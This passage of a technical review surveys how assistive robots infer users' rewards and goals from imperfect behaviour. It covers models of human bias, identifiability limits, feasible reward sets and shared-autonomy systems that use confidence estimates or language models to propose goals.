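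There are other ways to model the same lapse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* planner, who keeps to the preferences held at the start and would walk past the second shop. The paper proves that all three types behave identically under exponential discounting. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) describes a fast system that suggests an action and a slower one that can override it with effort. The choice of model affects how an assistant helps. If a wheelchair user turns towards the doughnut shop, an assistant that assumes no bias will speed up the turn, while one that assumes naive discounting will infer that the user wanted to go to the café.

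### When a known bias reveals more

The walk also shows how a bias can help the observer. A person who doesn't discount and goes to the café reveals only that they value it more than a doughnut. When a naive person gives in at the second shop, an observer who knows *k* can put both a lower and an upper limit on how much more they value the café.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect across many biases. They started from the Bellman equation for a person who always takes the best action, and altered one part at a time. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives the noisy-rational model. Changing the outcome probabilities models people who are too optimistic or overestimate their control over chance. Other changes model people who feel losses more than gains, care only about the most intense moment of an experience, or ignore rewards that are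 far away.

They then simulated people with each bias in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer a correct model of the bias. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except the one about gains and losses led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did. Extreme versions often made inference worse. Optimism of a particular strength was the most informative.

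Even random mistakes can help infer the reward. A perfect chooser always takes the preferred cup, however weak the preference. With β = 1, a noisy chooser takes it 73% of the time if it is one point better and 95% of the time if it is three points better, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy-rational behaviour reveals the reward completely, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

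In a driving simulation, a car had to merge, and its driver had one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared strongly about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake the car in front. Chan and colleagues measured the observer's uncertainty by the average of −log P(true reward), which is 1.39 when four rewards are equally likely. It stayed at 1.38 with the seven-step drivers but fell to 0.69 with the three-step drivers, about the value for two equally likely rewards.

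These gains depend on the observer using the correct model of the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisy-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further off. The observer assumes that the person compared the two, and infers that the distant one can't be much better.

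The comparison may exaggerate the damage a little, because the noisy-rational observer used a fixed β of 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β harms reward learning, and that fitting it can partly compensate for short-sightedness. But Chan and colleagues' other result suggests that a designer should still try to model the bias. Observers that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, usually did much better than the noisy-rational one.

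All these people were simulated and had one bias each, whereas real users have several at once. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their actions reveal more about what they want. That might work for someone teaching a robot in advance, but it would make little sense for someone relying on the robot for an everyday task such as getting lunch.

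### Users who couldn't show what they wanted

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging and fewer peanuts.

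Such cases are common with assistive robots, because their users can't make every movement. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. The assistant considers two rewards, one for keeping the coffee in the cup and one for spilling it. Suppose that each quarter of the cup is worth one point, β = 1, and both rewards start with equal probability. The user then gives a demonstration that spills 75%. If the assistant assumes the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the reward for spilling. If it assumes the only alternative was to spill everything, it assigns 0.73 to the reward for keeping the coffee in the cup.

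The designer seldom knows exactly what a user can do, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer for an assistant to overestimate or underestimate the user's abilities. They proved that, when users always show their best option, overestimating can make the assistant certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating can at worst keep it from learning anything. It learns nothing, for example, when it assumes the demonstration was the only one possible.

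Freedman and colleagues found that the harm and benefit of misjudging the user's options cancel on average if the user would make the same choice from the assistant's list as from the real options, and the assistant is as likely to assume too many alternatives as too few. The serious errors occur when the assistant's list contains a better option that the user didn't have. In the most extreme case, the user's choice is the worst on that list, and the assistant learns the opposite of the true reward.

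Waiting for users to reveal their limits takes too long, since they try to give good demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a user with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse option even once in 50 attempts. Their algorithm instead generates alternatives that the user could probably have managed. It adds small errors to the demonstration and looks for two similar movements, one that needs fewer joystick inputs and one in which the inputs change less. It then infers the reward by comparing the demonstration only with these alternatives.

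Ten students tested the algorithm by using a two-direction joystick to control a seven-joint robot arm. The researchers made each of three tasks impossible to demonstrate well. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the algorithm estimated the reward more accurately than a method that assumed users had no such limits, which learned to spill the coffee. The algorithm also beat a method that used only the noisy alternatives, and the students preferred it to both.

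The students had a known objective that they couldn't reach, which is the case the algorithm assumes. If a user wants the cup slightly tilted and holds it that way, the assistant may hold it perfectly upright instead, because the tilted cup was straighter than the generated alternatives. The designer also has to tune how these alternatives are made for each task.

### Foresight that varies from moment to moment

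How far ahead a person plans can change during a single task. A driver may look far ahead on an open road but only a moment ahead when another car is close. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method called SC-AIRL.

It starts from adversarial IRL, in which one neural network learns to distinguish people's actions from those of a simulated person, while the simulated person learns to make that harder. The competition produces a reward function. SC-AIRL trains several simulated people on the same reward, each of whom adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. When training is complete, another network learns how much weight to give each of them in each state:

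π(a | s) = the sum over depths *h* of p(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

Kim and colleagues applied it to 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it hadn't trained on.

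| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without learning a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight helped in both tasks, and letting foresight vary with the state helped further. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to shallow planning for pedestrians and to deep planning for drivers, so a designer can't assume that danger always shortens foresight. An assistant that only needs to predict the next action would still do better by copying people directly. A learned reward is more useful when the situation changes and the copied actions no longer suit it.

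The evidence that SC-AIRL finds a better *reward* is weaker. Its rewards correlated with those of standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, nearly as closely as the rewards from two runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from modeling how people pursue the reward more accurately. The inferred depths are also uncertain for individual people. On the highway task, estimates of how a driver's depth changed near a vehicle agreed poorly between training runs.

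### Users who are still finding out what they like

A new user of a feeding robot may not yet know which of three ways of presenting the spoon is most comfortable. Their early choices are experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will learn the wrong reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that sees such a user's choices but not how much the user enjoys the results.

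They first assume only that the user has *no regret*, meaning that the user's average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. The assistant can then do nearly as well as the user by predicting that the last choice was the best one. But it can't generally learn how good the other options are. A user who picks the first spoon position every time may dislike the other two or find all three equally comfortable.

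It can learn more from a user who makes noisy-rational choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. The assistant counts how often the user has picked each option and computes

estimated reward = (log of the option's share − the average log share) ÷ β

If β = 1 and the user picked the three positions 60, 30 and 10 times, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the differences between the estimates matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the user learns fast enough, the average error of these estimates also shrinks towards zero. Their bound on this error is loose for options the user rarely picks. They extend the method to tasks with many states by counting choices separately in each state, so the assistant learns little about states the user rarely visits.

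The method requires a known value of β, and it weights all of the user's choices equally, however old they are. If all ten choices of the third position came in the first twenty meals, the assistant will overrate that position long after the user has ruled it out. Giving recent choices more weight would correct this sooner, but the assistant would then estimate the differences from fewer choices.

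## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Every method for learning a reward has so far relied on a model of how users turn what they want into actions. Without a good model, more recordings may not help. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Parts of what a user wants are not identifiable from behaviour, even if the assistant knows exactly how the user acts in every state.

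### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is mild. Suppose a gripper is either at a cup or away from it, the user can tell it to stay or to move to the other place, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. A user with the "holding" reward gets one point for each moment the gripper stays at the cup. A user with the "arrival" reward gets one point when the gripper moves to the cup, gets nothing while it stays there, and loses two points when it leaves.

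| Place and command | Holding reward | Arrival reward | Q, holding | Q, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Away, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the cup, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| At the cup, move | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The two users have different Q values at the cup, but for both of them the gap between staying and moving is 1.5 points at the cup and 0.5 points away from it. The noisy-rational model depends only on these gaps. With β = 1, both users move towards the cup 62% of the time and stay at it 82% of the time, so we cannot tell them apart from any recording of this gripper.

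The rule that links the two rewards is *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γ × φ(next state) − φ(present state)

The potential φ can be any number for each state. Here φ is 2 at the cup and 0 everywhere else. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the user can't change.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the noisy-rational model fits a user's behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the user takes it. Other rewards fit equally well, but the paper also proves that this ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies on the same machine with the same discount factor, because which policy is better, and by how much, is the same under every reward that fits.

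The ambiguity matters when the machine or its surroundings change. Suppose a box now blocks the way, so a command to move towards the cup has no effect. Under the holding reward, moving is now no better than staying. Under the arrival reward, each attempt still earns a point, so an assistant that has learned this reward will keep pushing against the box.

Economists face the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of repeated choices is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Economists often solve the problem by fixing the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, at zero. If staying earns nothing in either place, only the arrival reward fits. But that answer is wrong for a user who enjoys holding the cup, so the designer needs a reason from outside the recordings to fix the reward this way.

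### The user who wants the opposite

A user who steers towards the left cup presumably wants it, but a user who wanted to avoid that cup and always chose the action that worked most against that goal would press the same buttons.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this into a general argument. It uses the term *planner* for the rule that converts a person's reward into a policy, including all of the person's skill and biases. The assistant observes only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

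| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, with some human biases | Wants the left cup |
| Reverses the reward, then plans in the same way | Wants to avoid the left cup |
| Takes the best immediate reward without looking ahead | One point for whatever the user in fact does |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | No preferences at all |

The planner in the last row works with any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Without further assumptions, an assistant also has no safe way to act, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

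Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the sensible planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both. If a pair fits the policy, adding roughly one line that runs the planner on the reward turns the pair's program into a program for the policy. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table come close to that minimum because they are little more than the policy itself. The reversed pair is about as short as the sensible one because it adds only two minus signs.

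Observing the user in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed planner with the reversed reward predicts the same actions as the sensible planner and reward on every table and with every machine.

### What the argument assumes

The argument allows a planner to be any rule. It also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if it can express simple operations, such as reversing a reward, in a few lines. Every ordinary language can do this, so the requirement is weak.

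Their claim that the true pair needs a *longer* program is a conjecture. They argue that the program has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than it affects what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still gives no reason to choose the true pair over its reverse.

The practical way to resolve the ambiguity in behaviour is to add assumptions about people. For example, a builder can rule out a user who always gets the opposite of what they want, because such a person would struggle to survive. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Even if the assistant asks the user, it has to assume that the answer is honest and accurate.

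These assumptions are hardly controversial for a user reaching for a cup. They are much less secure for the person who set off for the café and ate a doughnut. Evans and colleagues' observers disagreed about what that person preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that question order can change what people say about their own values. The argument is therefore a more serious problem for an assistant that overrules temptations than for one that corrects slips.

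### Learning biases instead of assuming them

A student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline has probably underestimated the work. An assistant that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue against choosing a bias in advance, and tests whether a program can learn from data how a person plans.

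They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not rule out the reversed user, so they add one of two assumptions. One is that the person's rewards on some tasks are known. The program learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards on the rest. The other is that the person is close to optimal. The program first trains a planner to imitate simulated optimal people, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour.

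The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. There were six types of people: naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, the short-sighted, those overconfident about where their moves would take them, those underconfident about it, and those with no bias. Each type was simulated with and without random noise, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

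| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias gained seven to ten percentage points over assuming noisy rationality. The version without the second assumption, shown in the last row, recovered almost none of the reward. Yet it was the best at predicting what each of the twelve types would do on new maps, so a builder who tested only predictions would have chosen it. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of actions, against 63.6% for the version that started near optimal.

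The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For the optimal person, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. The exact calculation also did well for most of the biased people without noise, although it ignored their biases. But it recovered only 8.7% for the person whose only flaw was noise, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve types. Better planning networks should reduce the reward lost when learning a bias. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for an assistant with one user, since the program that learned from known rewards was given 7,000 examples.

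### When the user model is slightly wrong

A builder's model of the user will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward, and prove one alarming result and one reassuring one.

When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joystick, then for any set of recordings and any user model, there is a possible user who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Suppose the recording contains a push at exactly 31.4 degrees. The proof changes how likely the user is to push within a tiny interval around that angle, depending on the reward. The interval is so narrow that the user's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the inference changes completely because it depends only on the probability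 density at the recorded angle.

No real user is likely to have peculiarities at precisely the recorded angles. The reassuring result excludes such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a smooth, downward-curving function of the reward's parameters. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average mismatch between model and user

where the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the states the user visits, and *c* is the least amount of curvature. Halving the mismatch therefore halves the bound.

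The guarantee is looser when *c* is smaller. For a noisy-rational user who chooses once between two cups, *c* is at most p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of choosing the preferred cup. With β = 1, this limit is 0.20 if the preference can be as strong as one point, but only 0.045 if it can be as strong as three. The guarantee is then more than four times looser, because a user who nearly always picks the same cup would hardly behave differently if the preference were stronger.

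Hong and colleagues describe the requirement as natural, but they found a simple navigation task that violates it. Under the requirement, someone who already prefers chocolate should never switch back to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. In their experiments with grid worlds and Lunar Lander, which used simulated biases and recordings of real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

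This is good evidence that improving a user model is worthwhile even if it stays imperfect. But both theorems assume that the correct user model would identify the reward, so they don't cover potential shaping or the reversed user. A badly wrong model can also still be unsafe, as simulations by Chan and colleagues showed.

### A bias that looks like a different world

Suppose a robot arm has two grips, which succeed 90% and 50% of the time. The user picks a grip for each attempt and learns from the results, but often misjudges them. They recognise a success with probability *u* = 0.8 and mistake a failure for a success with probability *v* = 0.2. To this user, the grips seem to succeed at these rates:

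0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this user's choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose grips really succeed 74% and 50% of the time. In their model, users start with a belief about each option's success rate. Before each attempt, they draw a plausible rate for each option from that belief and pick the option with the highest draw. If the two users start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. They then perceive success at the same rate, so their updated beliefs also have the same probabilities, and the same holds for every later choice.

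No method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which user made them. In simulations, trained classifiers and the theoretically best decision rule were right about 50% of the time, even after 800 choices. A distorted success rate can also lead the user to favour the worse grip. With *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.8, for example, the worse grip seems to succeed 55% of the time and the better one 35%, so an assistant that relies on the user's choices will favour the worse grip too.

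The theorem doesn't apply to an assistant that can see whether the arm is holding the cup. In the simulations, an observer that saw the outcomes could tell the users apart. The problem remains for results that only the user can judge, such as whether a mouthful of food arrived comfortably.

### Making the robot fail on purpose

Confirmation bias is different because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more a user expects an option to succeed, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Such users can get permanently stuck on a poor option. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

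The same stubbornness can expose the bias if an observer makes an option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's experience with a grip amounts to five successes and one failure, so they expect it to work 83% of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now expects success 23% of the time and will probably try something else, while a user who perceives every failure as a success expects it 95% of the time and carries on. In a simulation with these starting beliefs, 16 forced failures distinguished the two types of user about 95% of the time. When users could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only about ten failures because they soon stopped choosing the grip.

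The simulated bias was extreme, since at the start the biased user would notice fewer than one in 3,000 failures. The test also worked for weaker biases, though even 600 rounds weren't enough for some of them.

Forced failures don't expose every fixed bias. If *v* = 0, the biased user recognises every forced failure, just as an unbiased user does, so the test cannot distinguish them. With *v* = 0.2, as in the two-grip example, the user would mistake about three of the 16 failures for successes and end up expecting success 37% of the time instead of 23%. An observer could in principle detect this difference, but Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reliably identify such a bias and whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias. They did not test any of this on people.

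For someone who depends on a feeding arm, sixteen forced failures could mean watching it drop the spoon sixteen times. Biechy and colleagues consider even sixteen far too disruptive for real use, because it would frustrate users and destroy their trust. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and restrict tests to low-stakes settings with the user's consent. But a user who knows from giving consent that the failures are deliberate has no reason to think worse of the grip, so an unbiased user may keep choosing it just as a biased one would. Where a sensor can check the result, it is simpler to ask the user after ordinary attempts whether the grip worked and compare the answers with the sensor's readings. This comparison measures *u* and *v* directly.

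### Comparing the remedies

Each way of reducing the ambiguity replaces one assumption with another.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What the builder must assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known rewards | Separating errors from preferences | The user makes the same errors on their own tasks | Practice sessions |
| Several environments | Rewards that fit equally well on one machine | A roughly correct user model | More demonstrations and new set-ups |
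| Forced failures | Detecting confirmation bias | The form of the bias | Failed attempts and lost trust |
| A set of possible rewards | Avoiding a premature choice of reward | A limit on how badly the user acts | Less decisive help |

Tasks with known rewards are usually the best place to start. If a researcher asks for the left cup and the user steers left, that rules out the reversed planner. Researchers can also use the recordings to identify slips, slow reactions and false beliefs about the machine. The recordings are less useful for studying temptation, because someone told to walk to the café may not be tempted by the doughnut shop. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different biases on different kinds of task.

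Changing the environment can resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. With the box blocking the gripper and β = 1, a user with the holding reward would try to move 50% of the time, while one with the arrival reward would try 73% of the time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which a user's demonstrations would be most informative. The method estimates which aspects of the reward are still uncertain and how strongly they would affect behaviour in each environment.

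In tests with simulated users and 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, choosing the most informative maze each time achieved with 20 demonstrations what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The method often chose mazes in which the user couldn't reach any goal. The user then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all equally good. The method's mathematical guarantee requires a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, although the method learned faster without it. Choosing the most informative environment brought no advantage when all the environments revealed the same things.

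The method assumes a noisy-rational user with a known β. Villin and colleagues show that departing from this assumption adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the user is. A real user would also have to understand each new environment, because false beliefs about it would distort the result.

When ambiguity remains, the assistant can keep every reward that is still plausible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings of several people who act imperfectly. The builder sets a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best behaviour, and the method keeps the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Each new recording either shrinks this *feasible reward set* or leaves it unchanged.

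The same reasoning works for one user carrying coffee across two tables. Suppose each step adds one penalty point, each step above a laptop adds *w* more, and the builder assumes that the user's route is never more than one point worse than the best route. On one table, the user takes six steps round the laptop instead of four steps that include two above it. Going round is at most one point worse only if *w* is at least 0.5. On the other table, going round would take ten steps, and the user takes four steps, again with two above the laptop, which requires *w* to be at most 3.5.

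The limit on the user's errors replaces a detailed user model. If the builder sets it too low, the method may exclude the true reward, but too high a limit may make the set of possible rewards too large to be useful. Without a further condition, the set also includes a reward that scores everything equally, which fits any behaviour. When the assistant needs a single reward, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore pick the one that most clearly separates the recorded people's behaviour from a deliberately poor policy.

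The main simulation used a grid with 20 portals, and each simulated person knew how to use only one. It measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the maximum under the learned reward. As the number of people rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while with maximum-entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The comparison fixed β at 1 for everyone, and a better value might have narrowed the difference between the methods. Still, the result shows that people who each know a different part of a task can together reveal a reward that none of them could demonstrate alone.

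The assistant doesn't always need to narrow the set to one reward. If avoiding two steps above a laptop would take eight extra steps, going over it is better for every *w* from 0.5 to 3.5. If avoiding them would take four extra steps, going over is better when *w* is below 2 and going round is better when *w* is above 2, so the assistant has a reason to ask the user.

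## Goals that were not listed in advance

Considering several possible goals helps only if the user's actual goal is among them. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm whose assistant had two possible goals, a notepad and some tape. The user wanted to open a drawer beside the notepad. The drawer and notepad were both in front of the arm, so the assistant's help was useful at first. But the assistant gradually came to treat the notepad as the user's goal, and when the user turned towards the drawer, it kept pulling the arm towards the notepad. The two commands opposed each other and the arm got stuck.

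### How a wrong goal gains confidence

Bayes' rule divides all the assistant's belief among the goals on its list, so the belief shows only which of them fits best. Suppose each press towards the drawer keeps the gripper at the same distance from the notepad and moves it one step further from the tape. With the probabilities from the rail example, such a press has a 0.24 chance if the user wants the notepad and 0.09 if the user wants the tape. After six presses, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the notepad, a belief of 0.998.

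Yet the notepad explains those presses badly, which the normalised belief does not show. A user who wanted the notepad would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of making those presses, compared with 1 in 12 for six presses straight towards it. Even random pressing is a better explanation, because a user choosing among the three buttons at random would have had a 1 in 729 chance of making them.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the effect by moving a simulated arm along the best route to an unlisted goal. The estimated probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. An assistant that took control in proportion to that probability would have left the user with no control.

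### Checking whether any known goal fits

Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy estimates a separate β for each goal from the user's movements so far. A high β means the user is moving efficiently towards that goal. If β is low for every goal, the user is probably doing something else.

The estimate depends on how much cost the user has wasted if that goal is the right one. This is the cost so far, plus the cost of the best route from here, minus the cost of the best route from the start. Under Zurek and colleagues' approximation, the probability of the movements is proportional to β^(tk/2) × exp(−β × wasted cost), where *t* is the number of time steps and *k* the number of independent directions in each action. The first factor grows with β and the second shrinks. Adding a prior that favours low values of β, with strength λ, puts the peak at

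estimated β = tk ÷ (2 × (λ + wasted cost))

The assistant then sets

user's share of control = 1 ÷ estimated β, or 1 if that is smaller

Suppose ten steps have passed, *k* is 2 and λ is 1. If the user has wasted one point on the way to the notepad, β is 5 and the user keeps 20% of the control. If the user has wasted 19 points, β is 0.5 and the user has full control. These results again depend on the units of cost.

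Eleven people steered a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard. Zurek and colleagues compared the confidence-aware assistant with no help and with an assistant that took more control as the arm approached the most likely goal. When the goal was on the list, participants did about equally well with either assistant, and better with the confidence-aware one than with no help. They then tried to reach an unlisted goal and to pour from a cup, a skill the assistants lacked. On these tasks, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the confidence-aware assistant than with the other one, and did about as well as with no help, as expected when an assistant hands back control.

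The next step was to add the missing tasks to the list. Each participant demonstrated both tasks five times, and the assistant learned a cost function for each task through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Participants then poured more smoothly and with less effort with the assistant's help than alone. For the unlisted goal, the assistant reduced effort but not error.

The check can fail in two ways. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic user with a familiar goal may seem to be doing something new. A new goal directly behind a known one will also look like the known goal until the arm has passed the known goal, as the drawer at first looked like the notepad.

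Jonnavittula and Losey instead check whether the user's inputs resemble anything that user has done before. One neural network summarises the current movements as a code for the task, and a second predicts the next movement from what the user did in similar cases. A third, trained to distinguish real recordings from distorted copies, sets how much the robot helps. Ten people reached for a new cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and the researchers retrained the networks after every three attempts. After three to six demonstrations, people spent less of each attempt steering. The method suits someone who opens the same fridge every day, but the user has to do each new task alone the first few times.

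### Letting a language model write the list

To help on the first attempt, an assistant needs another source of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, which can infer what someone might do with a sponge and a dirty plate. The method is framed as a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a set of guesses, weights them by the evidence and regularly replaces the set. Each guess, or particle, is a possible goal.

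Software first turns the camera image into a written list of objects and positions. The language model receives this list and a history of completed and rejected goals, and several parallel calls each propose an action and an object, such as Open(Oven). The assistant groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how completely they cover what the model would suggest:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once ÷ number of proposals)

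It stops at a coverage of 0.95 and drops the goals proposed only once, so a scene with many plausible uses produces a longer list than one in which the user has just opened the oven with food in hand. Each remaining goal starts with a weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.

The assistant then updates the weights using the user's joystick input, averaged over one second. For each goal, it computes the movement that would help with that goal and compares its direction with that of the user's input. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The assistant multiplies each goal's weight by exp(β × (cosine + 1)), then normalises the weights.

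In this invented example, the model has made 20 proposals, including one that it made only once. The user pushes steadily towards the sponge, and β is 1.

| Goal | Times proposed | Starting weight | Cosine | After one update | After four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the oven | 10 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Pick up the sponge | 6 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Pick up the plate | 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

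The assistant starts helping when a weight exceeds 0.8, which happens here after the fourth update. The arm then executes 90% of the user's command and 10% of the assistant's, and only the user opens or closes the gripper. No weight can exceed 0.95, which keeps the assistant from responding slowly when the user changes their mind. If the cosine is negative for every goal, the user keeps full control, and the language model takes the failure into account when it proposes the next list of goals.

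That last test is more lenient than the one Zurek and colleagues use. The cosine is still positive when a user pushes at 80 degrees to the direction of a listed goal, so a wrong goal can gain weight, as the notepad did. The weak assistance and the frequent new lists limit the harm.

The language model writes a short program for achieving each goal, using basic functions such as moving the gripper to a position. The assistant stores these programs and fills in the current positions when it runs them. If it has no program for a goal, it interprets the user's input by assuming a straight path to the object. After the user completes the task, the assistant reduces the recorded movement to a few waypoints, which the language model uses to write or correct the program for next time.

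Fu and colleagues compared the particle filter with plain joystick control, *SAPS* and CASPER, an earlier system that also uses a model to guess the goal. Twelve people did tabletop tasks, each limited to 90 seconds. In the first two scenes, the particle filter and CASPER started with the same programs, and SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations per task. The particle filter had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than CASPER or SAPS. In the third scene, for which no method had been prepared, the particle filter reached 100% success by the third attempt, while SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time even though users told it the goal aloud.

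The particle filter did not clearly beat the plain joystick on success or completion time, but people spent less time steering with it. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred it, and the other preferred the joystick. People repeated the tasks in the third scene three times only with the particle filter, so practice may have contributed to the improvement there. The objects had markers on them, so recognition errors did not affect any of the methods. The participants were around 22 years old on average and came from a university campus, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for disabled users.

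### Making one guess and asking

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a mobile robot with two arms, in which the user approves the robot's guess about their intent before it acts. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, lists plausible pairs of skills and objects. A second model then picks one pair based on recent images of the robot's movement. This selection runs several times in parallel while the user steers, and if enough runs pick the same pair, the robot announces its guess. The user accepts or rejects it with a key press, and if they accept, the robot carries out the whole step alone.

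Common sense can help identify a user's goal when their movement is misleading. If a user carries a jar of pasta past a laptop towards a cooking pot, the laptop may be closer, but the pot is the only sensible place to pour the pasta. In a study with 13 people and three tasks of several steps, CASPER succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for full manual control, and reduced the average time from 256 to 218.5 seconds. Two older methods, which chose the object by distance or by Bayes' rule, succeeded 40.3% and 45% of the time, even though Liu and colleagues had CASPER choose the skill for both methods.

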